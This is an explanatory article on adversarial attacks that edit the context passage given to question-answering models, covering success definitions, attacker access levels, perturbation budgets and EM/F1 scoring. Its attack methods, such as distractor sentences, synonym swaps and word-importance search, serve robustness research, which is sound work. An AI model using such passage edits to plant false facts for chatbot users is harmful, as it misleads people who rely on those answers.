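# Attacks on question-answering models that alter the context passage: how they are defined, limited and measured

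## How question-answering models read a passage and how their answers are scored

A question-answering model takes a question and a passage and returns an answer based on the passage. Search engines, customer-service chatbots, and medical and legal reference tools use such models. Anyone who can edit the passage may be able to change the answer without changing the question. Since at least 2017, researchers have built attacks that do this, both to test how well the models understand text and to expose their weaknesses.

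One passage in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is about Super Bowl 50. In it, Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl. The previous record holder, John Elway, was 38 when the Broncos won Super Bowl XXXIII and later became Denver's general manager. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang (2017) use this item as the opening example in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A strong model of the time answered correctly until they added a misleading sentence to the passage.

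The context passage, C, is the text the model receives along with the question. The gold answer is the one the dataset records as correct, here "John Elway". The victim model, F, is the model under attack, and F(q, C) = a means that F returns answer a when given question q and passage C.

### From tokens to probabilities

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It joins the question and the passage into a single sequence, with a separator between them and an extra signal on every token to mark which part it belongs to. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates through a process called attention. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens in the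 sequence and uses the weighted average to update that token's vector. After a dozen or more rounds of this, each vector depends on the whole sequence, so an attacker who edits one word can shift the vectors of words several sentences away.

The model uses the vectors to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each option it could choose. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose that only three tokens in the Super Bowl passage could begin the answer, and that "John" has a logit of 4, "Peyton" 2 and "Denver" 0. The probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an edit to the passage raises the logit of "Peyton" to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "John" drops to 27%. An attacker can therefore succeed by raising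 the logit of a wrong option as well as by lowering that of the right one.

Papers on attacks use the word "logit" loosely. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines its score as the logarithm of the answer's probability and calls that the logits too.

### Picking a span, writing text, answering yes or no

Many models can answer only by pointing at a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, introduced, computes one probability for each word being the start of the answer and another for its being the end. It then returns the span with the highest product of the two, provided that the end does not come before the start. BERT follows nearly the same recipe. It learns a start vector S and an end vector E and compares them with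 the vector Tᵢ of each token:

P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

The formula for the end has E in place of S. The score of the span from i to j is S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and the model predicts the highest-scoring span. Ranking spans by this sum gives the same order as multiplying their start and end probabilities, because the softmax denominators are the same for every span in the passage.

For datasets that include questions the passage cannot answer, Devlin and colleagues add an empty span at a special marker in front of the text. The model returns a span from the passage only if the best one outscores the empty span by more than a threshold, which the developers tune on held-out data. A span-picking model's mistakes can therefore only be returning the wrong words from the passage or returning no answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer must make sure its words appear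 in the passage.

Text generators can return an answer that appears nowhere in the passage. They can also handle other formats, such as yes/no questions, because they produce every answer as text. The standard example is T5, introduced by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. It takes the question and the passage as input and generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already generated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The large language models behind current chatbots generate answers in the same way. *UnifiedQA* (2020) describes a single text-to-text model that covers four question formats and performs on par with eight models, each specialised for a single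 dataset.

Answering yes/no questions is a classification task. A BERT-style model feeds the vector of the marker at the front of the sequence into a small output layer with one logit for "yes" and one for "no". The usual dataset is BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which pairs each of 16,000 questions that people typed into Google with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The paragraph mentions only that they reached the finals once and lost, so the reader has to infer "no". Recognizing a paraphrase is enough to answer fewer than 40% of the questions. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%. The best model in the 2019 paper reached 80.4%, and human annotators reached 90%.

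Li and colleagues call questions such as who, what and why "informative queries" and yes/no questions "boolean queries", and they observe that few attacks suit both. A boolean query has only one wrong answer, and attack methods designed for text classifiers need little change to work on it. Informative queries have many possible wrong answers, some of which overlap with the right one.

### The datasets

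Four other datasets supply most of the open questions in the attack literature.

- SQuAD 1.1 has over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a span of the paragraph, as Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, required.
- SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not; Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write them so that the paragraph always contains a plausible wrong answer.
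- NewsQA, from Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles, written by people who had seen only the headline and summary points, with spans of the article as answers.
- NarrativeQA has 46,765 questions about whole books and film scripts, and Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, asked annotators to answer in their own words.

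### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues defined the two scores that nearly all of this work reports. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats the model's answer and the gold answer as bags of tokens, in which order does not matter, and combines two fractions:

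precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the model's answer

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the gold answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if they share no tokens

SQuAD's development and test questions have several gold answers each, because different people mark slightly different spans. The model gets the best score that it achieves against any of them. The score for the dataset is then the plain average over its N questions:

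EM = (1/N) Σᵢ EMᵢ and F1 = (1/N) Σᵢ F1ᵢ

where EMᵢ is 1 for an exact match on question i and 0 otherwise.

If a model answers the Super Bowl question with just "Elway", its precision is 1 because its one token is in the gold answer. Its recall is 1/2 because it found one of the two gold tokens. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. The table gives other possible answers.

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
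|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Elway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elway | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| John Elway, who led the Broncos | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Peyton Manning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the answers to four separate questions, the model would have an EM of 25% and an F1 of 56%. Two of the three answers that score zero on EM name the right man. F1 can also be too lenient, since any other quarterback called John would earn 0.5 for his first name. When Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of others, humans got 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on EM, mostly because they disagreed about inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". An attack that only shifts where the answer span starts or ends can therefore cut EM sharply without making the answer wrong in substance.

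F1 is never lower than EM on the same answers. An answer that exactly matches a gold answer has precision and recall of 1, so its F1 is also 1. Any other answer has an EM of 0, and F1 cannot be negative. Because F1 is at least as high as EM on every question, its average is too. The two scores are equal for one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", and for unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, where both are 1 if the model abstains and 0 otherwise.

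Under the standard definitions, F1 cannot be lower than EM for the same set of answers. This allows a quick check of published tables, which some fail. Li and colleagues report that after their attack T5 has an F1 of 4.67 and an EM of 5.68 on SQuAD 1.1, and an F1 of 3.61 and an EM of 24.42 on NewsQA. The two columns may cover different questions, or the F1 may pool tokens across the whole dataset before computing precision and recall, in which case a few long wrong answers can pull it below EM. Either way, the columns are not the standard pair, and it would be unwise to compare them with scores from elsewhere.

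Two other reporting habits can confuse a newcomer. Jia and Liang call average F1 "accuracy", and attack papers sometimes report EM and F1 on NarrativeQA, as Li and colleagues do. EM and F1 suit answers that people copied from the passage better than answers they composed, and only about 44% of NarrativeQA's gold answers appear word for word even in the story's summary. Kočiský and colleagues therefore score models with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, measures from machine translation and summarisation that compare a generated text with reference texts.

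### What the attacker can see

An attack's difficulty depends heavily on what the attacker learns from the victim model. At the least informative level that still involves running the model, the attacker submits a question and a passage and gets back only an answer. Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, works this way. It tries a handful of candidate sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores, which makes this the realistic case for an outsider.

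Probabilities make the search much easier. Most single-word edits leave the answer unchanged, so an attacker who sees only answers cannot tell a useless edit from one that nearly worked. If the attacker can also see the probability of "John Elway" fall from 87% to 70%, they know to keep that edit and build on it. Jia and Liang's second attack, AddAny, needs these probabilities because it assembles a string of words one at a time and must check at each step whether the model is getting closer to an error.

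Attention weights show which tokens the model drew on most heavily, and some attacks use them to choose which words to change. The weights are internal to the network, so ordinary users never see them, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need the victim model's own weights. Li and colleagues' algorithm takes the attention network as a separate input from the victim model, so an attacker could use weights from an open model and hope that the victim gives weight to similar words.

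Gradients require the most access, because the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute them. A gradient measures how fast the model's error would grow if a token's vector moved slightly in a given direction. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens, while testing words by deleting them requires one run of the model per word. The attacker still has to find a real word whose vector lies in roughly the direction that increases the error.

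Attacks with full access to the model, including its gradients, are usually called "white-box", and authors agree fairly well on that term. "Black-box" is much vaguer. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for attacks that see output probabilities ("soft-label"), attacks that see only the answer ("hard-label"), and attacks that choose their edits using substitute models, without querying the victim. *Learning to Attack* (2020) divides black-box attacks into the same three groups but calls them "score-based", "decision-based" and "blind". *TextHacker* (2022) mixes the two sets of terms, contrasting "score-based" with "hard-label". AddSent and AddAny are black-box under any of these schemes, although AddAny could not run against a service that returns only answers.

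## What counts as deceiving the model

Researchers use two formal definitions of a successful attack. Under the first, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer. The second is based on the model's score across a set of altered examples, and it restricts how the attacker may alter them. The same edit can count as a success under one definition but not the other.

### A changed answer

Li and colleagues state the aim of their attack, QA-Attack, in one line. The attacker looks for a perturbed passage, C', on which the victim model no longer returns its earlier answer a:

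F(q, C) = a and F(q, C') ≠ a

The attacker makes C' by replacing some of the words in C.

This definition is convenient because it doesn't require a gold answer, which someone attacking a live service may not have for every question. The attacker can run the model before and after an edit and compare the results. A program can do this without human help, which matters when an attack tries many candidate passages per question. But the comparison assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same question and passage, which is not true of text generators that pick their words partly at random.

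On its own, though, the formula places almost no limit on how the passage is changed. An attacker could satisfy it by deleting the sentence containing the answer or replacing the passage with one on another subject. The formula also doesn't define "≠" for text. A change in the model's answer from "John Elway" to "Elway" would count, even though the answer is still right.

Li and colleagues also define the letter a in two different ways. In their problem statement, it is the model's own output. In their algorithm, it is the "reference answer", and the algorithm keeps only candidate passages on which the model returns something other than a. They also compute F1 and EM against reference answers. Both definitions appear in the 2024 preprint and the later journal version.

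The two readings differ only when the model's original answer is wrong. In that case, if a is the original answer, an edit that happens to correct the model counts as a success. If a is the gold answer, even an edit with no effect counts as a success, because the model's answer already differs from a.

Such questions are common. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9 for T5 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.8 on NewsQA before any attack. Since EM cannot exceed F1, at least 11% of T5's original answers on SQuAD 1.1 and 33% on NewsQA match no gold answer exactly. Some of these will be nearly right, and the rest are wrong.

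### The Duchy of Normandy

One example in Li and colleagues' 2024 preprint is a question of this kind, which asks who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. According to the passage, the Normans formed the duchy by treaty with the French crown, and it became a formidable principality under Richard I of Normandy. The model answers "The French crown" before the attack and "William I of Normandy" after it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis finished while the journal paper was under revision, repeats the example and prints extracts from both passages. They differ in five places. "Martial spirit" becomes "warrior spirit", the Normans "invaded" rather than "founded" the Kingdom of Sicily, an "expedition" becomes an "invasion", the Battle of Hastings becomes a siege, and Richard I becomes William I.

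The question comes from SQuAD. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists three gold answers for it, all "Richard I", so the model was wrong before anyone edited the passage. The question is slightly awkward because the passage names several Norman rulers, but a language model can answer it. Another copy on Hugging Face includes answers that a language model generated from the unedited passages, and its answer to this question is "Richard I".

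The perturbed passage says that the duchy flourished under William I, and that sentence mentions no Richard, so a careful reader would now give the same answer as the model. The model went from a wrong answer about the original passage to a right answer about the edited one. QA-Attack counts this as a success under either reading of a, because "William I of Normandy" differs from both "The French crown" and "Richard I".

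The standard scores do not show any damage either, and F1 against the gold answer, "Richard I", rises after the attack. The model's original answer, "The French crown", shares no word with the gold answer, so its F1 is 0. Its answer after the attack, "William I of Normandy", shares the token "I", which gives a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.33.

The companion example in the thesis is more convincing. The question is whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story, and the passage lists real crimes that inspired the director. The attack changes "inspired by real-life events" to "influenced by real-life incidents", along with three other words that have little bearing on the question, and the model's answer changes from yes to no. Most people would give the same answer to both versions because the list of real crimes is still there, though a strict reader might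 find "influenced" a little weaker than "inspired".

### Gold, original and supported answers

Telling these cases apart requires two answers besides the gold one. The original answer is what the model returned before the attack, right or wrong. The supported answer is what a careful human reader would give from the perturbed passage. All three are the same when the model starts out right and the edit leaves the relevant facts alone, but they can differ otherwise, which is easy to overlook.

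The table uses the Normandy question, and the gold answer is Richard I in every row. The bottom row is the published example, and the others are invented.

| Original answer | Answer after the edit | Supported answer | Success if a is the original answer? | Success if a is the gold answer? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard I | William the Conqueror | Richard I | Yes | Yes | The edit deceived the model |
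| Richard I | William I | William I | Yes | Yes | The model followed the new facts |
| Richard I | Richard I | William I | No | No | The model missed the new facts |
| The French crown | Richard I | Richard I | Yes | No | The edit corrected the model |
| The French crown | William the Conqueror | Richard I | Yes | Yes | One mistake replaced another |
| The French crown | The French crown | Richard I | No | Yes | The edit had no effect |
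| The French crown | William I | William I | Yes | Yes | The model followed the new facts |

Only in the top row does the edit make the model lose a correct answer that the passage still supports. A definition that admits this case and no other needs three conditions. With g for the gold answer and S(q, C') for the supported answer, they are:

F(q, C) = g, S(q, C') = g, and F(q, C') ≠ g

The middle condition, that the gold answer is still the supported answer after the edit, makes an attack valid. It also takes the most work to check, because a program can run F as often as needed, but S is a human judgement, and checking it properly means asking people. This is probably why automated attacks tend to leave the condition out of the formula and rely on careful word choice to meet it.

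Careful word choice doesn't always preserve the correct answer. Li and colleagues describe their edits as preserving the meaning of the passage, but in discussing which words are worth attacking, they also note that changing "always" to "sometimes" can invert the correct answer to a yes/no question. If it does, a model that changes its answer is responding correctly to the edit.

Yes/no questions also make accidental corrections more likely. T5 scores 85.2 on BoolQ before the attack, so it gets about 15% of the questions wrong. With only two possible answers, any valid edit that changes a wrong answer corrects it. An attack scored only by changed answers would get credit for every such correction.

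Whether it matters that the model merely followed the new facts depends on the purpose of the test. *Intuitive or Dependent?*, a 2023 paper on how large language models handle conflicting prompts, makes this kind of edit deliberately. It takes a passage from the same Wikipedia article as the Normandy question, which says the Normans gave their name to Normandy in the 10th and 11th centuries, and changes the dates to the 8th and 9th. The paper labels the new dates the "misleading answer". Someone who planted them on a reference site could mislead people who use a chatbot to search it, and a security team would want to know. But the chatbot would have read its source correctly. Its error would be trusting the source, so a model that reads more carefully would still repeat the false dates.

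### A score over altered examples

Jia and Liang build the supported answer into their definition. Their adversary is a function that takes an example (C, q, a), in which a is the gold answer, and returns a new example (C', q', a'). It may consult the model while doing so. They then average the model's F1 over all N new examples and call the result adversarial accuracy:

Adv(F) = (1/N) Σᵢ F1(a'ᵢ, F(q'ᵢ, C'ᵢ))

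This formula does not include the model's original answer. Instead, the new examples must be valid, meaning that a human would judge a' to be the correct answer to q' given C'. They must also be "close" to the originals, a term that Jia and Liang define loosely and that later authors have defined more precisely in various ways.

The validity requirement addresses the Normandy problem. An adversary may change Richard I to William I, but must then record William I as the new answer. The model gets a full score for returning "William I" and a lower score for still returning "Richard I". The general definition can therefore test whether a model responds to a change in the facts, which the changed-answer formula cannot do because it counts a model that ignores every edit as perfectly robust.

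Jia and Liang's own attacks use only part of this freedom. They add a sentence s to the passage and leave the question and answer unchanged, so the new example is (C + s, q, a). This example is valid as long as s does not contradict the gold answer. Most later work on altered passages also keeps the gold answer fixed. In this narrower sense, an attack is valid if the altered passage still supports the gold answer.

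*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) applies the scheme both to questions that can be answered from the passage and to questions that cannot, scored by F1 or EM. For an unanswerable question, an added sentence does harm if it leads the model to give an answer, and it is valid only if it does not supply a real one.

However, a fall in the average score can understate the number of deceptions, because answers that the attack corrects offset some of those it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an attacker then makes valid edits to all the passages. Of the 80 correct answers, 30 become wrong. Of the 20 wrong answers, 5 become correct, 10 change to a different wrong answer and 5 stay the same. The changed-answer formula gives 45 successes, but only 30 are real deceptions. If each answer scores either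 0 or 1, adversarial accuracy is 55%, a fall of 25 points.

Adversarial accuracy also includes examples that the adversary could not alter. When AddSent cannot produce an acceptable sentence, it returns the original example, and the model's score on that question counts as usual. Adversarial accuracy is therefore a fair summary of how well a model performs against a particular adversary, but a poor measure of how often an edit deceives the model once the attacker has made one.

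Jia and Liang use a stricter count when they study the model's errors. They keep only the questions that the model originally answered exactly right, and divide them into those it still gets right and those it now gets wrong. Adding the validity requirement gives the three conditions above.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

All the definitions so far describe untargeted attacks, in which any change or any error will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular answer t in advance and succeeds only if the model returns it:

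F(q, C') = t, where t ≠ a

A targeted attack is harder because the attacker has to make the model give a particular wrong answer, not just any wrong answer, but it is also closer to what an attacker with a motive would want. A company that tampers with product reviews wants a chatbot to recommend its own product, and gains little if the chatbot recommends a competitor's. The distinction disappears for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

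The target must also differ from the answer the edited passage supports, or the attack doesn't show a failure of reading. If the target had been "William I", the Normandy edit would have succeeded because it names William I as the ruler, but the model would have read the passage correctly.

AddSent and AddAny are untargeted. AddSent looks for the worst answer, whatever it is. AddAny stops when the model's top answer has an F1 of 0, so a shortened version of the right answer is not enough. Li and colleagues also accept any change, and they leave targeted attacks to future work.

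In practice AddSent comes close to being targeted. It adds a distractor sentence containing a fake answer such as "Jeff Dean". The sentence resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it. When the attack worked, the model's new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, but it was not always the fake answer. For a question about how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence was about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption". That answer counts as a success only under an untargeted score.

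The word "targeted" has other uses in this literature that can mislead readers. Jia and Liang use "Targeted Model" for the model under attack in a table on whether attacks carry over from one model to another. Li and colleagues expand TASA, the name of a rival attack, as "Targeted Adversarial Sentence Analysis", although the title of the paper that introduced it uses "twin answer sentences attack".

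### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can be deceived because it reacts to unimportant differences, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity, or because it fails to react to important ones, which they call overstability.

A question-answering model is oversensitive if its answer changes when an edit leaves the passage's meaning unchanged. Oversensitivity is familiar from computer vision, where adding noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier change its label. The nearest equivalent of such noise in text is a paraphrase. Attacks that replace words with synonyms, including QA-Attack, target this weakness.

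Faint noise cannot change what a picture shows, so an attacker who adds it doesn't need to show that the correct label still applies. But changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and Jia and Liang point out that most edits alter the meaning at least somewhat. An attacker who relies on paraphrase must therefore show that each replacement preserves the meaning. In the Normandy passage, swapping "martial" for "warrior" preserved it, but swapping Richard for William did not.

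Jia and Liang instead targeted overstability. In their example, one sentence says Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and another says Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Any reader can see that these are different events, but a model that treats them as equivalent will accept the sentence about Tadakatsu as an answer to a question about Tesla. The attacker changes a name or date in the question so that it asks about something else, then adds a sentence to the passage that answers the altered question, leaving the evidence for the right answer in place.

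This is called overstability, even though the model's answer changes, because the model does not distinguish the person or year in the added sentence from the one in the question, and so gives a wrong answer. With both weaknesses, the supported answer stays the same and the model's answer changes, so they can be told apart only by looking at what the edit did to the text.

Good evidence suggests that the models of the time matched words more than they compared meanings. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which leaves most of a long question intact but can make a short one unrecognisable. As overstability would predict, the attack failed more often on short questions. Of the questions on which the BiDAF ensemble (several copies of the model working together) withstood the attack, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed.

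*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analysed 100 AddSent examples using attribution, a measure of how much each input word contributes to a model's prediction. The attack failed when the added sentence left out a content word of the question that had a high attribution. In one case, keeping the word "Australia" in the added sentence was enough to change the model's answer. An attacker can thus alter words that contribute little to the prediction, even if they are essential to the meaning, as long as the few that contribute most stay in place.

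Overstability does not explain every successful attack. Jia and Liang also tested AddCommon, which adds a string of ten common English words without deliberately taking any from the question. The string has no meaning that a model could confuse with an answer, yet it lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7% to 46.1%. The drop looks more like oversensitivity to irrelevant text. The same models apparently had both weaknesses, and an attack that adds text can exploit either.

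A model can also be overstable in a way that distractor sentences would not reveal. If an edit replaces Richard I with William I and the model still returns Richard I, its answer is wrong for the edited passage, but the changed-answer formula does not count it as an error. To catch this, the tester has to alter the facts and look for answers that stay the same. Jia and Liang propose a similar test for machine translation, which changes the meaning of the input and searches for cases in which the output does not change.

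## How the limit on passage changes is defined

The perturbation budget sets what the attacker may change, and so defines precisely the closeness that Jia and Liang require. It can be a number of words, a length, a list of synonyms, a minimum score or a set of words that must not change. Each kind of rule allows some edits that change the correct answer.

### Why text has no faint noise

Attacks on image classifiers have a natural limit. The brightness of a pixel is a number, often from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most a small amount ε:

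|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

A small enough ε keeps the noise too faint to see.

A word cannot be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "Richard" and "William". A reader who compares the original and altered passages can see every substitution. The limit therefore has to be on how much the meaning changes, which no formula measures directly.

The distance between word vectors is an unreliable replacement for ε, because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors even if they mean different things. AddSent relies on this when it swaps a name in the question for its nearest neighbour in vector space, which turns "ABC" into "NBC".

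### Number or share of words replaced

The simplest budget counts the positions at which the two passages differ, known as the Hamming distance:

H(C, C') = Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≠ c'ᵢ] ≤ k

The term in the sum is 1 if word i has changed and 0 otherwise. QA-Attack replaces five words by default. Dividing H by the passage length gives the share of words replaced. If the attacker can also insert or delete words, the positions no longer line up, so changes have to be counted as single-word insertions, deletions and replacements.

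A fixed number of edits changes a smaller share of a long passage than of a short one. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, report an average passage length of 137 tokens in SQuAD 1.1 and 784 in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Five replacements would change 3.6% of an average SQuAD passage but only 0.6% of an average TriviaQA passage. The attacks they tested did less damage on datasets with long passages, which they attribute to the limited number of edits. A model tested on long passages may therefore look more robust than it is.

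Two papers can also set the same limit on edits but count them differently. TASA rewords the answer sentence and adds a false copy of it to the passage, with up to five edits in each. It first replaces pronouns with names, and these changes do not count towards either limit.

Counting the changed words doesn't measure how much each one matters. In the Normandy passage, a single replacement, Richard I with William I, reversed the relevant fact. The location of an edit also matters. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studied naturally occurring edits to SQuAD 2.0 passages and found that, for answerable questions, the edit left the answer sentence unchanged in 71.5% of cases where the model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where it went from right to wrong.

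The number of edits made in an experiment may also differ from the number intended. For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) corrupted passages that a fact-checking system had retrieved. When the target was three corrupted passages, the rule that substitutes numbers corrupted all three in only 6% of cases. The three corruption rules were therefore not comparable, and Fasolino withdrew an earlier ranking of them.

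### Length of inserted text

For attacks that add a string s to the passage, the natural limit is on its length:

C' = C + s, with |s| ≤ d

AddAny adds exactly ten words, about 7% of an average SQuAD passage. Another option is to set the ratio of the new passage's length to the old one's, |C'| / |C|. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) does this when it pads a passage with related but unnecessary material. Each difficulty level has its own range of ratios, and a padded passage must reach that range to be included in the test.

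Neither limit restricts the content of the new text. Ten words are enough to state that the passage is wrong and give a different answer. Jia and Liang do nothing to prevent AddAny's strings from contradicting the gold answer, and rely on the strings being gibberish in practice.

### Allowed synonyms

A budget can instead list the permitted substitutes for each word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write S(x, i) for the words allowed at position i of text x, including the original word. The permitted texts are then

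B(x) = {x' : x'ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i}

Letting every word change, but only to a close substitute, is the closest equivalent in text to the limit on pixel changes in images. One method starts each word's list of substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. It then removes neighbours beyond a set distance and substitutes that make the text much less likely according to a language model. TASA takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings, and PPDB, a collection of paraphrases.

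Small differences in meaning add up if an attacker may replace a word repeatedly. When Jia and colleagues grouped words by following chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow only one replacement per position, chosen from the substitutes for the original word.

A list of permitted changes that suits one task may not suit another. In Jia and colleagues' example, the permitted changes to a film review include replacing "best" with "better". The review remains positive, but if the question is which film the critic considers the best, the edit may remove the evidence for the answer.

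### Sentence similarity and fluency

Instead of limiting individual words, an attacker can edit freely and discard results that score badly. To score similarity, a neural network turns the old and new sentences into vectors u and v. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which must reach a threshold τ:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ τ

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such a threshold with BERT vectors and tune τ for each task.

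Similarity scores can miss a changed fact, because two sentences that differ only in a name share a topic and most of their words. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* uses a stricter test, in which a language model judges whether the new text entails the original. This should catch a changed name, but the test doesn't check entailment in the other direction, so a passage can pass if it keeps all its old claims and adds misleading new ones.

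The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how surprising a language model finds a text. For a sentence of T tokens,

PPL(s) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. A limit on perplexity rules out garbled sentences and odd word choices, but not false statements, which can be fluent.

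TASA combines the two scores into a single quality rule for the reworded answer sentence:

U = USE similarity − PPL(new) / PPL(old), with U ≥ −2

The first term measures how similar the new sentence is to the old one, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns sentences into vectors. The second term measures the change in fluency by dividing the new sentence's perplexity by the old one's, both computed with a small version of the language model GPT-2. This ratio is 1 if perplexity is unchanged and 2 if it has doubled. An unedited sentence therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0. If an edit lowers similarity to 0.9 and raises perplexity from 40 to 100, U is 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, and the sentence passes.

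Subtracting one term from the other lets good fluency make up for poor similarity. The table shows how far perplexity may rise at each level of similarity.

| USE similarity | Largest permitted PPL(new) / PPL(old) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.0 | 2.0 |

This rule alone would allow a fluent sentence on an entirely different subject. TASA makes that unlikely by changing only certain words and taking the replacements from its synonym lists. A separate model also checks that the passage still answers the question. The quality rule does not apply to the false copy of the answer sentence.

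The rule has a modest effect. When Cao and colleagues removed it, BERT's exact match on SQuAD 1.1 under attack fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the average perplexity of the passages rose from 41.2 to 44.5, compared with 33.3 for the unedited passages.

Many papers report similarity and perplexity without enforcing a limit on either. Li and colleagues report both scores for the passages that QA-Attack produces, but state that the scores do not directly measure what a human would notice.

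### Protected parts

Some budgets put certain words off limits. If A is the set of positions that the gold answer occupies in the passage, the rule is

q' = q, and c'ᵢ = cᵢ for every i in A

TASA follows both parts of this rule. Cao and colleagues do not change the question because it is short, averaging 11 tokens in SQuAD 1.1, and small edits easily change its meaning. Before comparing TASA with TextFooler, a synonym attack designed for other tasks, they also modified TextFooler to protect the answer.

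A rule against editing the answer would have blocked the Normandy edit, which replaced part of the gold answer. But an attacker can leave the answer in place and change the facts stated about it. In the Super Bowl passage, changing "XXXIII" to "XXXII" leaves "John Elway" untouched, but the passage no longer states who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The rule also doesn't protect yes/no questions, because they have no answer span.

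### How large a small budget is

Even a budget of a few words allows an enormous number of passages. If the attacker replaces exactly k of n words and each word has m substitutes, the number of possible passages is

C(n, k) × mᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k positions, and mᵏ is the number of ways to fill them. The table gives the totals for a 120-word passage with two substitutes per word.

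| Words replaced | Possible passages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 240 |
| 2 | 28,560 |
| 3 | 2.2 million |
| 4 | 131 million |
| 5 | 6.1 billion |

If 120 words in a passage can each be replaced by either of two alternatives, there are C(120, 5) × 2⁵, or about 6.1 billion, ways to replace exactly five of them. Testing all of these passages for a single question would take about ten weeks at a thousand model runs per second. With no limit on the number of replacements, there are 3¹²⁰, or about 10⁵⁷, possible passages. Jia and colleagues found that the film reviews in their tests had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions.

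Only a very small share of these versions might deceive the model. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that well-trained models had harmful substitutions close to almost every input, but that these were a very small share of the permitted versions. In one test, the model withstood more than 90% of random substitutions on 90.66% of inputs. Random testing can therefore make a model look safe when a determined attacker would succeed.

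### The query budget

The query budget limits how many times the attacker may run the victim model, which affects how well the attacker can search. The perturbation budget determines which altered passages are acceptable.

Attackers avoid testing billions of passages by first finding which words matter. A common method is deletion scoring, which removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. For a 120-word passage, this takes 121 runs, including one on the unedited text. If the attacker then replaces the five highest-scoring words, trying both substitutes for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to test. The whole search takes 153 runs, although it may miss a better combination that involves other words.

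AddAny can run the model thousands of times per question, while AddOneSent adds a human-approved sentence without running it. TASA limits its runs by scoring only the words in the answer sentence that also occur in the question.

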